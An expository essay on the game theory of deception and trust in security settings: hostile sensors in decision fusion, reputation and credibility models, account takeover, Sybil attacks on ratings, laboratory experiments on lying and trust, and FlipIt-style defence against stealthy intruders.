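A receiver will rarely know how many sensors are hostile. If it prepares for too many, it may lose accuracy or time. Suppose a receiver with ten sensors uses Li and colleagues' rule and allows for four hostile sensors when only one is hostile. Its guaranteed performance is then 5I, compared with 8I if it had allowed for one. Ren and colleagues' results imply that a receiver can avoid this loss, at least in the long run, if the sensors are equally reliable in both states. One detector can then achieve the best rate for every number of hostile sensors up to a chosen maximum below half of the total.

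In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015) compare several kinds of knowledge about the attacker. In their simulations, 20 sensors report on ten yes-or-no questions, and honest sensors are wrong 10 percent of the time. Hostile sensors reverse their readings with a probability that the attacker chooses. The receiver guesses this probability and looks for the set of answers that best explains all the reports.

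| What the receiver knows | Error with a majority vote | Error in equilibrium with the better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 sensors are hostile | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Exactly 9 are hostile | 27.9% | 0.16% |
| Fewer than half are hostile | 15.4% | 0.07% |
| Each is hostile with probability 30% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Each is hostile with probability 40% | 23.9% | 18.7% |

The better rule compares the sensors' answers across questions. A sensor that always lies disagrees with the honest ones on nearly everything, so the receiver can identify it and invert its reports. Constant lying is therefore not always the attacker's best strategy. With six hostile sensors, the attacker does about as well as it can by sending random reports, which tell the receiver nothing. With nine, it uses the strategy of constant lying half of the time and sends random reports the other half.

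*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) also covers a simpler defence, in which the receiver ignores sensors that often disagree with the joint decision. Abrardo and colleagues find that such a rule is wrong 7 percent of the time in the case with nine hostile sensors. The rule does much better than a majority vote, but it discards reports that the receiver could have inverted.

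The last two rows of the table show much higher errors, even though only six or eight of the 20 sensors are hostile on average. If each sensor is hostile with probability 30 percent, hostile sensors outnumber honest ones 1.7 percent of the time and equal them another 3.1 percent. If the receiver is always wrong in the first case and wrong half of the time in the second, its error is about 3.3 percent, which matches the table. Nearly all of this error therefore comes from cases where at least half of the sensors are hostile. The receiver benefits more from a guarantee that hostile sensors will always be a minority than from a low average number of them.

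### When sensors fall together

One stolen password or flawed software update can compromise many sensors at once. Suppose each of five sensors is hostile with probability 10 percent, and the receiver has enough readings to eliminate honest mistakes. If the compromises are independent, the chance that at least three sensors are hostile is 0.9 percent. If all five share a password, so that they are either all honest or all hostile, that chance is 10 percent, although the average number of hostile sensors is the same.

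Adding sensors reduces the risk of a hostile majority only if the sensors are independent. If each sensor has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of a hostile majority among 15 independent sensors is about 1 in 30,000, but it is still 10 percent if all 15 share a password.

Kailkhura and colleagues assume that each sensor is hostile independently of the others. Ren and colleagues instead set a maximum number of hostile sensors, which can allow for shared weaknesses if the receiver counts every sensor that a single attack could compromise. If three of five sensors send their reports through one gateway, an attacker who takes over the gateway controls a majority, so the receiver should plan for three hostile sensors, not one. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (2013) studies networks in which sensors report through one another, and treats the network's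 layout as part of the defence. An attacker who can create fake identities may be able to win a vote without taking over any genuine sensor.

### A few well-protected sensors

Ren and colleagues also consider sensors that the attacker cannot compromise. If r of the m sensors are protected, the best possible ρ under attack is the larger of (m − 2n)C and rC. For five sensors, this gives:

| Hostile sensors | None protected | One protected | Two protected |
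|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3C | 3C | 3C |
| 2 | C | C | 2C |
| 3 | 0 | C | 2C |

Protecting one sensor does not change these rates if at most two are hostile, because the other four already provide enough redundancy. If three may be hostile, protecting one lets the receiver eventually reach the right answer, which would otherwise be impossible, and this holds even if the other four are all compromised at once.

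When time is short, the benefit is larger than the rates suggest. With two hostile sensors and one reading each, a receiver who relies only on the protected sensor is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for the vote.

The model assumes that a protected sensor cannot be compromised, which is true of few real sensors. If receivers follow one sensor whenever the others disagree, an attacker also gains more by controlling it. Protection that was enough when the sensor had one of five equal votes may then be too weak.

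## Can a record of honest behaviour be relied on?

A receiver with a single source can't compare reports, but it may have years of earlier messages that proved true. Such a record can help because it shows what kind of sender this is, or because the sender benefits from the record and doesn't want to ruin it.

Suppose a supplier gains 1 in each period in which a customer trusts it, and values a gain one period later at 0.9 of a gain now. Lasting honesty is then worth

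1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the customer never again trusts a supplier who has deceived it, the supplier loses overall from a deception worth 8 but gains from one worth 12. Ten years of honest small invoices are therefore little protection against a very large false one. The size of deception that this threat can deter also depends on how much the deceiver values later gains. An intruder with an even chance of losing access before the next period should value that period's gains at most half as much as the same gains now, which makes honesty worth at most 2. Frequent resets, which reduced the attacker's time in control in FlipIt, may also make the remaining intruders quicker to lie.

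### An enemy who behaves like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who doesn't know the sender's motives. A sender can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can build the same reputation and then use it to deceive the receiver.

A simplified version has two rounds and uses invented numbers. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver has the same payoffs as the clerk, gaining 1 from acting on a true report and losing 4 from acting on a false one, and therefore the same 80 percent threshold. In the second round, all payoffs are 2.5 times as large. The receiver learns after each round whether the report was true.

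In the second round, an enemy no longer has a reason to protect its credibility, so it lies and gains 10 if the receiver believes it. In the first round, a lie gains it 4 but exposes it. If it reports truthfully instead, it loses 1 because the report helps the receiver, but it keeps the chance of gaining 10 in the second round.

If the receiver starts out 90 percent sure that the sender is a friend, an enemy tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second. The receiver learns nothing about the sender from the true report, because a friend would have sent it too.

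If the receiver starts out only 70 percent sure that the sender is a friend, enemies can't always tell the truth in the first round and wait until the second to lie. A true first report would leave the receiver's belief at 70 percent, and it would ignore the second report. But if enemies always lied in the first round, a true report would prove that the sender was a friend, and every enemy would want to send one. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth 58 percent of the time in the first round. A true report then raises the receiver's belief to exactly 80 percent, and the receiver acts on the second report half of the time, which makes lying at once and waiting equally good for the enemy.

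An enemy would have less reason to wait before lying if the stakes in the second round were smaller. Suppose the receiver again starts out 90 percent sure that the sender is a friend, so that it acts on the first report even if every enemy lies. If the second round's stakes were less than 1.25 times those of the first, an enemy would lie immediately, and a true first report would prove that the sender was a friend. A record is therefore good evidence only if the sender passed up lies that would have benefited it at the time. A hundred true messages about trivial matters may just be preparation for a later lie.

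Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply Sobel's reasoning to politics and expect partnerships to last until one partner exploits the trust they have built. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a related case, in which everyone knows that a spy is an adversary but not whether it has secret intelligence. The spy withholds its information for a while so that its target acts more openly. An intruder who is reading a company's email has the same reason to send nothing.

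### How a small doubt can sustain honesty

The incentive to stay honest seems to disappear if everyone knows when a relationship will end. In the last period, a self-interested sender has no reason to protect its reputation, so it deceives, and the receiver doesn't trust it. Honesty in the period before therefore brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

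Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, address Reinhard Selten's chain-store version of this puzzle. The store faces a possible rival in each of a series of towns. A price war hurts the store more than giving in does, but it might deter later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the store gives in. A price war in the town before would therefore deter nobody, so the store gives in there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town.

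Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store then fights early rivals to pass for one that enjoys it. Suppose a rival gains 1/2 if the store gives in and loses 1/2 if it fights. With n towns left, the rival stays out if the probability that the store enjoys fighting is above (1/2)ⁿ. A probability of one in ten is enough to keep the rival out with four towns left, and one in a thousand is enough with ten. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also find that a costly fight against an early rival can be rational because it deters others.

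Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a sender is honest whatever happens. Otherwise the sender is an opportunist, who gains from each honest message that the receiver trusts and gains more from cheating. A receiver who needs to be 80 percent sure of each message should trust the sender if the chance of the honest type is at least 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of messages left. With a 10 percent chance, the receiver should therefore trust the sender when 11 or more messages are left.

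In a series of 100 messages, an opportunist is honest for the first 89 and then cheats with increasing probability. Those 89 true messages don't change the receiver's estimate of the chance that the sender is the honest type, which stays at 10 percent. The receiver is right to trust all 89, but only because of what the sender still has to gain.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) extends the idea to two players who can both cheat. In each round, a player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move.

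A tit-for-tat player never cheats a partner who has just cooperated, so a player who cheats such a partner reveals that it is self-interested. Both players then cheat until the end and gain nothing more. Cooperating keeps future gains possible, and the more rounds remain, the larger those gains are. With enough rounds left, they exceed the gain from any single betrayal.

Suppose each player gets 1 per round when both cooperate and 0 when both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 1.5 and the other player loses 1. With a 10 percent chance of facing a tit-for-tat player, the formula from Kreps and colleagues rules out cheating while more than 73 rounds remain, at least in equilibria that the players couldn't jointly improve on. This holds whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. Kreps and colleagues describe their limits as loose, so cheating may start much later. Andreoni and Miller's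 *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a laboratory test of the model.

However, not every kind of doubt about a player sustains cooperation. If one player might simply enjoy mutual cooperation, but both know that the other doesn't, both cheat from the first round. These results also depend on the sender gaining something from trust while it is honest, whereas an attacker who gains only from lies is closer to the enemy in Sobel's model.

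### Records that are hard to interpret

In these models, the receiver can tell afterwards how the other side behaved. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies receivers who see past messages but not the facts behind them. If a pump is faulty on half of all days and a station reports a fault on half of all days, the station may be right every day or may be reporting at random. The receiver can't tell which from the reports alone, however many there are.

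Liars can also pass off their lies as honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, find that an opportunist with imperfect inside information can mislead investors repeatedly without the public ever being sure that he is dishonest. Suppose an honest analyst is right 90 percent of the time, while a dishonest one with equally good information reverses one forecast in ten and is right 82 percent of the time. A wrong forecast cuts the odds that an analyst is honest by 44 percent, but about six correct forecasts restore them.

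A wrong report may also come from an honest sender with limited ability. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models people delegating tasks to AI agents, treats honesty and ability as separate parts of the sender's type.

Worrying about its record can make an honest sender less informative. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an unbiased adviser may hold back the truth early on to avoid looking biased and losing influence later. An honest security firm might similarly play down a severe flaw to avoid looking like a firm that exaggerates.

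### When the source changes hands

A record describes whoever controlled the source at the time. Suppose that each week there is a 2 percent chance that an attacker takes over an account unnoticed, keeps it, and imitates its owner. The probability that an attacker has control after ten weeks is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Ten weeks of true messages don't lower the probability that an attacker controls the account, because the attacker would have sent them too. The probability passes 20 percent in the twelfth week, and from then on the clerk could no longer trust the account if an attacker might start lying. After a year the probability is 65 percent.

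If the attacker's imitation is imperfect, only the recent part of the record helps. Suppose an intruder has a one in four chance of giving itself away each week. If nothing odd has happened, the probability of a takeover levels off at about 6 percent, whether the clean record is ten weeks or ten years long.

A takeover also removes the incentive to protect the record. The owner of the account would lose 10 by deceiving a customer, but an attacker would lose only its access and leave the owner with the ruined reputation. A better record makes the account more valuable to steal, though it also gives the owner more reason to defend it.

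### False ratings and disposable identities

Many online systems turn past behaviour and other users' ratings into a public score. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, warn that such scores are vulnerable to fake reviews, collusion and Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities.

Suppose a seller has 30 genuine ratings that average 2 out of 5. Ten fake ratings of 5 raise the average to 2.75, and 60 raise it to 4. Song and Barber describe a filter that gives less weight to users who often disagree with everyone else. That should work against ten fake users, but with 60, the honest users are the ones who disagree with the majority, so the filter would give them less weight. A receiver combining sensors could hope that most of them were honest, but if identities are free, an attacker can always create a majority.

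Free identities also weaken the penalty for lying. If the supplier in the first example can return in the next period under a new name, and customers trust newcomers at once, it gives up only the 1 it would have earned by being honest. It therefore gains from any deception worth more than 1. If it had to keep its name, the deception would have to be worth more than 10.

Some deceivers don't even need a new name. Fu, Li and colleagues, in *Trust Exploitation and Attention Competition*, model a malicious account on a social network that mixes harmful posts with trustworthy ones. If a share α of its posts is trustworthy, the fraction x of users who trust it changes at the rate

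α(1 − x) − (1 − α)x.

An account's trustworthy posts win over users who don't yet trust it, and its harmful posts drive away some who do. The fraction of users who trust the account, x, settles at α, the share of its posts that are trustworthy. The reach of the harmful posts, which is their share of the account's posts times x, is then α(1 − α). If posting is free and there is no penalty, the account maximizes this reach by being honest half of the time.

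Fu and colleagues let the network's administrators set a penalty that rises with the square of the rate of harmful posts. The table omits the cost of writing trustworthy posts.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the profit rate from harmful posts | Posts that are harmful | Users who trust the account | Reach of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

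The first penalty halves the number of harmful posts but cuts their reach by only a quarter, because more users now trust the account. Unlike Sobel's enemy, which must choose one moment to exploit the trust it has built, this account can exploit trust and rebuild it indefinitely, since users who see a harmful post may come back later.

### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

One remedy is to make trust slower to regain than to lose. In Fu's equation, an account gains and loses trust at the same rate, but Song and Barber note that online trust tends to build gradually and decay quickly. If harmful posts destroyed trust four times as fast, and there were no penalty, the malicious account would do best to make a third of its posts harmful. The reach of those posts would fall from 25 to 11 percent. The faster loss of trust would hurt honest users too. If others mistake one in 20 of an honest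 user's posts for harmful, it would reduce the fraction who trust that user from 95 to 83 percent.

Another option is to charge for new identities. If a supplier can gain 5 by deceiving, a new identity has to cost at least (5 − 1)/0.9, or about 4.4, to make honesty the better choice. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, which is 44 percent of what lasting honesty is worth to them.

Customers could instead refuse to trust newcomers for their first six periods, and each newcomer would lose about 4.7. The two figures are close because both methods have to make the loss from starting afresh about equal to the gain from a deception. Waiting is more wasteful because it benefits nobody, whereas someone receives the fee. It also shuts out people who need to be believed only once, such as a witness reporting an emergency.

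Preventing Sybil attacks on a vote can be just as costly. Suppose 100 honest users vote on something worth 1,000 to an attacker. The attacker needs slightly more than 100 fake identities to outvote them, so each identity must cost about 10 to make the attack unprofitable. The honest users then pay about 1,000 in total, as much as the attacker could have won. They pay less if they already hold an identity that is hard to fake, such as an employee card.

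*Deception, Identity, and Security*, by Casey and colleagues, considers wireless networks that devices form among themselves, for instance after a disaster. A device that claims to be cooperative may be deceptive, and the receiver can trust it or challenge it to prove its identity. The paper proposes that each device hold digital assets that it can lose in a challenge, so that someone running many fake identities has to risk assets on each.

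In the simulations, when a receiver trusts a cooperative sender, each gains 0.5. When a receiver trusts a deceptive sender, the receiver loses 4 and the sender gains 4. When a receiver challenges a message, the receiver loses 0.5 and a deceptive sender loses 4. With these payoffs, a receiver should trust messages without challenging them if fewer than 22 percent of senders are deceptive. Senders no longer gain more by deceiving than by cooperating once receivers challenge about 47 percent of messages.

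Casey and colleagues simulate 800 devices that copy successful strategies and sometimes change them at random. They find that a population in which everyone is honest about its identity can be stable. They also test a shared database of strategies that the network has verified as cooperative. The database is meant to leave deceivers to learn on their own, but verifying that a strategy is cooperative is much of the original problem. They also mention that hostile receivers can challenge a cooperative device until its assets run out and it can no longer prove its identity.

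Receivers can also start with small stakes and raise them gradually. Suppose a deception always gains the sender 15 times as much as one period of honesty. With constant stakes, lasting honesty is worth only 10 times one period's gain, so the sender does better by deceiving. If the stakes grow by 5 percent a period, lasting honesty is worth 18 times the current period's gain, so the sender does better by staying honest. The growth has to continue, though, because a sender who can foresee its end will also foresee that honesty will stop being the better choice.

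Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, work out how fast stakes should grow when the sender is unsure of the receiver's motives. A biased receiver acts against its own interest early on so that the sender will keep telling it the truth. The possible facts are 0 and 1, and a biased receiver prefers an action b higher than the truth. If b is 1, their formula puts about 5, 19 and 76 percent of the total stakes in three successive rounds, so an honest receiver whose motives are in doubt may wait until the last round for three quarters of the benefit. With a larger possible bias, the stakes should start smaller and grow faster, but if the bias is below 1/2, the sender does best with the largest stakes first.

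Rising stakes also gave the enemy in Sobel's model a reason to wait, so raising the stakes over time may only delay a deception until the round where it does the most harm. A fixed limit on how much a deceiver can gain from any single message avoids this. If the limit is 10, the supplier who must keep its name has no reason to lie, though honest suppliers with larger invoices then have to go through a challenge. The limit should not rise with the length of the record, because an attacker who takes over an old account has bypassed the fee and the waiting period, and would inherit any higher limit its owner had earned.

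## Do people and software agents decide as the models predict?

The models so far assume that players know what everyone stands to gain and always choose a best response. The thieves and inspectors in Rauhut and Junker's experiment didn't quite behave that way, and experiments on trust and lying have found other departures from the models. These departures matter to a defender because a strategy that works against an attacker who calculates correctly may do badly against one who doesn't.

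### Trusting a stranger with money

The best-known experiment on trust is the investment game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Two strangers start with $10 each. The first can send any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second then decides how much, if anything, to give back. As EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains, the game was played only once and in complete anonymity, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

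A second player who cares only about money keeps everything, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing. Each then finishes with $10, although together they could have had $40. In the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and they sent $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). Sending money pays only if the second player returns more than a third of the tripled amount. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) notes that the first players lost money, as they have in many later studies, so the second players must have returned less than a third on average.

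*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. It found that the amount people send depends on whether payment is random and whether the partner is simulated, and that the amount people return depends on how much the experimenter multiplies the money. Johnson and Mislin's earlier paper, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 games and attributed about 40 percent of the variation in trust and 30 percent of the variation in trustworthiness to differences in experimental procedure. A result from one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how trusting people are in general.

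*Measuring Trust* treats the amount sent in the game as a measure of trust, but people may also send money out of generosity or because they enjoy a gamble. The study also includes a test closer to the clerk's problem. Participants state how much they would value an envelope, addressed to them and containing $10, that an experimenter will drop on purpose. Someone who values it at $6 presumably thinks they have about a 60 percent chance of getting it back. Participants don't know who will find the envelope, just as the clerk doesn't know who wrote the email.

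In the investment game, the first player knows that the partner can be fair or unfair, and both can gain if the partner is fair. A partner who keeps everything has betrayed the first player. Invoice fraud is different because the supplier hasn't betrayed the clerk who pays a false invoice; the clerk has mistaken an attacker for the supplier.

The difference may affect how careful people are. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) describes work by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which people demanded better odds before trusting another person than before accepting an equivalent lottery. In the clerk's threshold rule, fear of betrayal would add to the loss L. If it added 2 to a loss of 4, the threshold would rise from 80 to about 86 percent. A clerk who thinks of fraud as an impersonal hazard, like a worn sensor, might not be as cautious.

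People also cooperate in games where players who reasoned back from the last round would not. In *Trust and Uncertainty in Strategic Interaction* (Jagadale and Vemuri, 2025), 16 pairs of students took turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money, which ended the game, or pass, which let both piles grow. At the sixth turn, for example, the taker got 24 rupees and the partner 6. Taking always pays more than letting the partner take on the next turn, so the first player should take at once. On average, players waited until about the sixth turn, or the fourth if the computer could end the game at random. Jagadale and Vemuri suggest that trust was greater when the number of turns was fixed, but some of the difference comes from the random rule itself, because only about one game in four would have reached a sixth turn under it even if nobody took the money.

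### Who lies, and for how much?

*Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) describes in detail Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, which tested whether people lie to earn more money. The sender knew what two options were worth to each player and claimed that one of them would earn the receiver more. The receiver then chose an option without seeing the payoffs. About 80 percent of receivers followed the message, and senders expected roughly that, so a sender who cared only about money would always have lied.

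For comparison, Gneezy had other participants choose between the same options directly. Their choice took effect 80 percent of the time, and the other player had no say.

| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Participants who chose the selfish option directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Many people who would take the money were unwilling to lie for it. Believing the message was also reasonable for receivers. In the first two cases they earned more by following it, and in the third they would have gained only about 40 cents on average by doing the opposite.

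Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, argue that the results fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome that lying brings. If so, the share of liars among people who want the selfish outcome should be about the same in every row. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives 55, 40 and 57 percent. These shares are only roughly constant, but Hurkens and Kartik could not reject the hypothesis with Gneezy's data or their own new experiments.

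Battigalli and colleagues propose guilt as an explanation. In their model, a sender feels guilty to the extent that the receiver ends up with less than the sender thinks the receiver expected. Suppose a sender thinks the receiver expects $10 and would give up θ dollars to avoid causing each dollar of disappointment. In the second row, a lie leaves the receiver with $5 instead of $15, which is $5 less than expected. The sender gains $1, so lying is worthwhile only if θ is below 0.2. The limit is 1 in the first row, where the receiver gets only $6 even if the sender tells the truth, and 2 in the third row. Lying rates are higher in the rows with higher limits.

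Guilt could also explain why people who are otherwise honest lie freely in some settings. Battigalli and colleagues quote the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who writes that he never lies outside poker but considers lying about a past hand part of bluffing. His opponents don't expect the truth, so a lie doesn't disappoint them.

Neither explanation gives the clerk much reassurance. Gneezy assigned participants the role of sender, whereas attackers choose it, so if half of the population would never lie, few attackers who send false invoices will come from that half.

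People who dislike lying can deceive in other ways. *Deceptive Communication* finds that senders prefer evasion to a direct lie, especially if they can tell part of the truth. In *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2007), senders could pay to say nothing. Many did, and those who told the truth more often also tended to stay silent more often. A detector that looks only for false statements would miss partial truths and silence.

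### Messages that should carry no information

In the experiment reported in *Beliefs and truth-telling* (Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl, 2012), both sides knew that their interests conflicted, whereas Gneezy's receivers did not. The sender sees which of two equally likely payoff tables applies and tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which one it is. The receiver then picks a table. A correct pick gives the receiver 3 and the sender 1, and a wrong pick reverses these payoffs. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing from the message about which table applies.

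The 168 students in Madrid told the truth significantly more than half the time. About 31 percent made a choice that didn't fit their stated beliefs, such as telling the truth to a receiver they expected to trust them. Another 36 students expected receivers to trust exactly half the time, which made lying and telling the truth equally profitable, and 27 of them told the truth. In a second experiment, 86 students played for the same payoffs without messages, and the share whose choices didn't fit their beliefs fell to about 21 percent. This suggests that some of the honesty comes from a reluctance to lie, not from confusion about the game.

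Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested a version of Crawford and Sobel's model with 74 participants. The sender saw a number between −100 and 100, and the receiver tried to match it. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 80 above the true one in half of the rounds and 40 above it in the other half. With a bias of 80, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. With a bias of 40, the sender can at best reveal whether the number is below −80. In some groups senders could send only a number, and in others they could write anything.

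| | Average gap between the truth and the receiver's choice | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative equilibrium | 45.6 | 0.37 |
| Participants sending numbers | 43.6 | 0.47 |
| Participants writing text | 39.0 | 0.64 |

The equilibrium figures follow from the rules of the game. Receivers learned more than the theory predicts, but with numbers alone the average gap shrank by only about 4 percent. Minozzi and Woon report that 25 years of experiments have found the same pattern. Less information gets through as interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but senders tend to just add something to the true figure, so receivers can work out more than predicted.

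Being able to write free text, as a fraudster can in an email, mostly benefited the senders. With a bias of 80, it raised their earnings by $1.16 a round, while the receivers' gain of $0.14 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Receivers may also respond to cues unrelated to the sender's honesty. In *Truth and Trust in Communication*, participants did either a cooperative or a competitive exercise before playing a game like Gneezy's. Receivers trusted the advice less after the competitive exercise, although advisers were equally honest in both groups. A general warning about fraud might similarly make clerks refuse more requests without helping them recognize which ones are fraudulent.

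### People playing FlipIt

For *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) recruited 310 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person played a practice round and five paid rounds against a computer. A round lasted 20 seconds, and the computer moved at regular intervals of one to five seconds. Each move cost as much as a player earned from one second of control.

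Since the computer never adapted, this experiment tests whether people can find a best response, and not whether they reach an equilibrium. The best response is to move just after each of the computer's moves. Anyone who did so perfectly would have control almost all the time and earn about $0.30 a round, while a tie paid $0.10. Participants earned $0.11 on average, so they captured less than a tenth of the possible advantage. The most successful participant did far better, with $1.29 over five rounds out of a possible $1.50 or so. (The paper gives an average total of $0.58, but its separate averages for men and women imply about $0.55.)

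Participants who knew that the computer moved at regular intervals earned slightly more than those who knew nothing about its strategy, by about 1.5 cents a round. Information also helped participants learn. In the paper's regression, a 30-year-old who knew nothing about the strategy improved by about 0.1 cents a round, compared with 0.7 cents for one who knew that the intervals were regular, how long they were, and when the first move came.

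It would be risky for a defender to conclude that regular resets are safe against human attackers. The participants had less than two minutes of paid play, while an intruder may have months and can use software like Oakley and Oprea's learning algorithm.

Basak, Cerny and colleagues (2018) suggest in *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game* that a defender could use differences between people to tailor its strategy to types of attacker. Nochenson and Grossklags found that people who enjoy demanding thought performed better, but the effect was small. Someone one standard deviation above average on this trait earned about 0.3 cents more a round. A defender also can't use a questionnaire to measure this trait in an intruder.

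### Learning that never settles

Experience may not correct players' errors. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's options are equally good, so a player who chooses them at the wrong rates loses nothing, and sees no sign of the error in their own results, as long as the other side keeps to its own rates. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008), a pilot study of a different security game, found that participants were willing to experiment but rarely converged.

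*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) uses simulated players to study which strategies emerge through learning in a game of deception. Senders see the result of a coin toss and either report it truthfully or lie, and receivers either believe the report or assume the opposite. A sender gains when the receiver is wrong, and a receiver gains by being right. Players copy others in the same role who have higher payoffs, and are more likely to do so when the difference is large.

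In a very large population, the share of senders who lie grows whenever more than half of receivers believe them, and the share of receivers who believe them shrinks whenever more than half of senders lie. Both shares therefore cycle, as in the clerk's game. If the stakes are equal and both shares start at 60 percent, they swing between 36 and 64 percent forever.

Over a full cycle, each share averages exactly 50 percent, the equilibrium value. A researcher who looked only at these averages would conclude that the players were in equilibrium, even though a receiver who knew the current stage of the cycle could exploit it.

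In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each role, as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of crime. The role with less at stake is then more likely to win. Players with more at stake copy each other faster, so they tend to settle on a single strategy first, and the slower side then adopts whatever beats it. If companies lose more from false messages than attackers lose from failed ones, this would favour the attackers. However, the simulated players can only imitate, so once no receivers doubt, none ever will again, even if every sender lies. Real receivers could change their minds, so the endless cycle seems the more realistic of the two results.

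### Playing against an opponent who makes mistakes

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, however badly the opponent plays. In Peeters and colleagues' game, a receiver who decides by tossing a coin gets 2 on average whatever the sender does. The intruder in the detector game similarly had a guaranteed success rate.

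This safety means giving up gains. Suppose senders tell the truth 60 percent of the time. A receiver who always trusts them then earns 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, but earns only 1 if the senders notice and start lying every time. Compared with the safe payoff of 2, trusting gains 0.2 if the senders haven't noticed and loses 1 if they have, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they have noticed is below one in six.

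The clerk's game differs because a refused request leaves the attacker worse off without benefiting the company. In equilibrium, the clerk acts on one request in five and attackers ask for a change in 60 percent of their emails. The table gives the company's total over 1,000 emails if attackers ask more or less often than that.

| Share of attackers' emails that ask for a change | Clerk refuses all requests | Clerk acts on one in five | Clerk acts on all |
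|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | +10 | +48 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | −13 | −64 |

The equilibrium strategy isn't safe here. The one-in-five rate makes attackers indifferent between asking and not asking, so those who ask every time have no reason to stop, and the company loses to them. Against timid attackers, the same strategy gives up most of what the company could gain.

Commitment also works only if attackers calculate well enough to respond to it. When the clerk commits to act on only 19 percent of requests, attackers must notice that each false request loses them 0.05 on average. People who failed to collect most of the money available in FlipIt may not notice such a small loss. If attackers keep asking every time, the company loses about 12 instead of gaining about 18. Acting on only 10 percent of requests raises the attacker's average loss to 0.5, which is easier to notice.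 The company then gains about 10 if attackers stop and loses about 6 if they don't.

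## What should defenders do differently once they assume a compromise?

A company that assumes an attacker already controls part of its system may do better to limit what that part can do and how much other parts rely on its information than to spend more on keeping attackers out.

Suppose a company has 100 servers, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of controlling each one. If every server can reach all the others, a single compromised server exposes the whole network. The chance that at least one is compromised is 63 percent, so the attacker can reach 63 servers on average. If the company divides the network into ten sealed segments of ten servers, the average falls to about 10. The company would have to cut the risk to each server by nine tenths to get the same result through prevention alone.

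*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models a game that begins with the attacker already inside the network. The defender has to choose what to protect without knowing where the attacker is.

### Passwords, keys, machines and audits

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012), in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply FlipIt, the game of repeated stealthy takeovers, to four routine tasks.

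| Resource | Defender's move | Cost of a move | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email account | Change the password | About $17 | Change it at random times |
| A key that protects an employee's files | Replace the key | About $1 | Replace it often enough that theft doesn't pay |
| A virtual machine | Restore it from a clean copy | A couple of minutes | Use virtual machines to make resets cheap |
| A cloud provider's compliance with its contract | Run a remote spot check | Not estimated | Make checks unpredictable and hard to recognise |

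The $17 comes from a 2004 case study of help-desk calls about passwords. For the cost of a break-in, Bowers and colleagues use a 2008 report that stolen email passwords sold for $4 to $30 on underground markets. They assume, for illustration, that control of the account is worth $2 a day to either side.

Changing passwords every 90 days was common practice at the time. But an attacker who can discover a regular schedule like this one is in control almost all the time, so the company spends 19 cents a day on resets for no benefit. In this model, it would do better never to change passwords.

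Random resets do better. The table gives the best average interval, with the attacker's share worked out from the paper's formulas.

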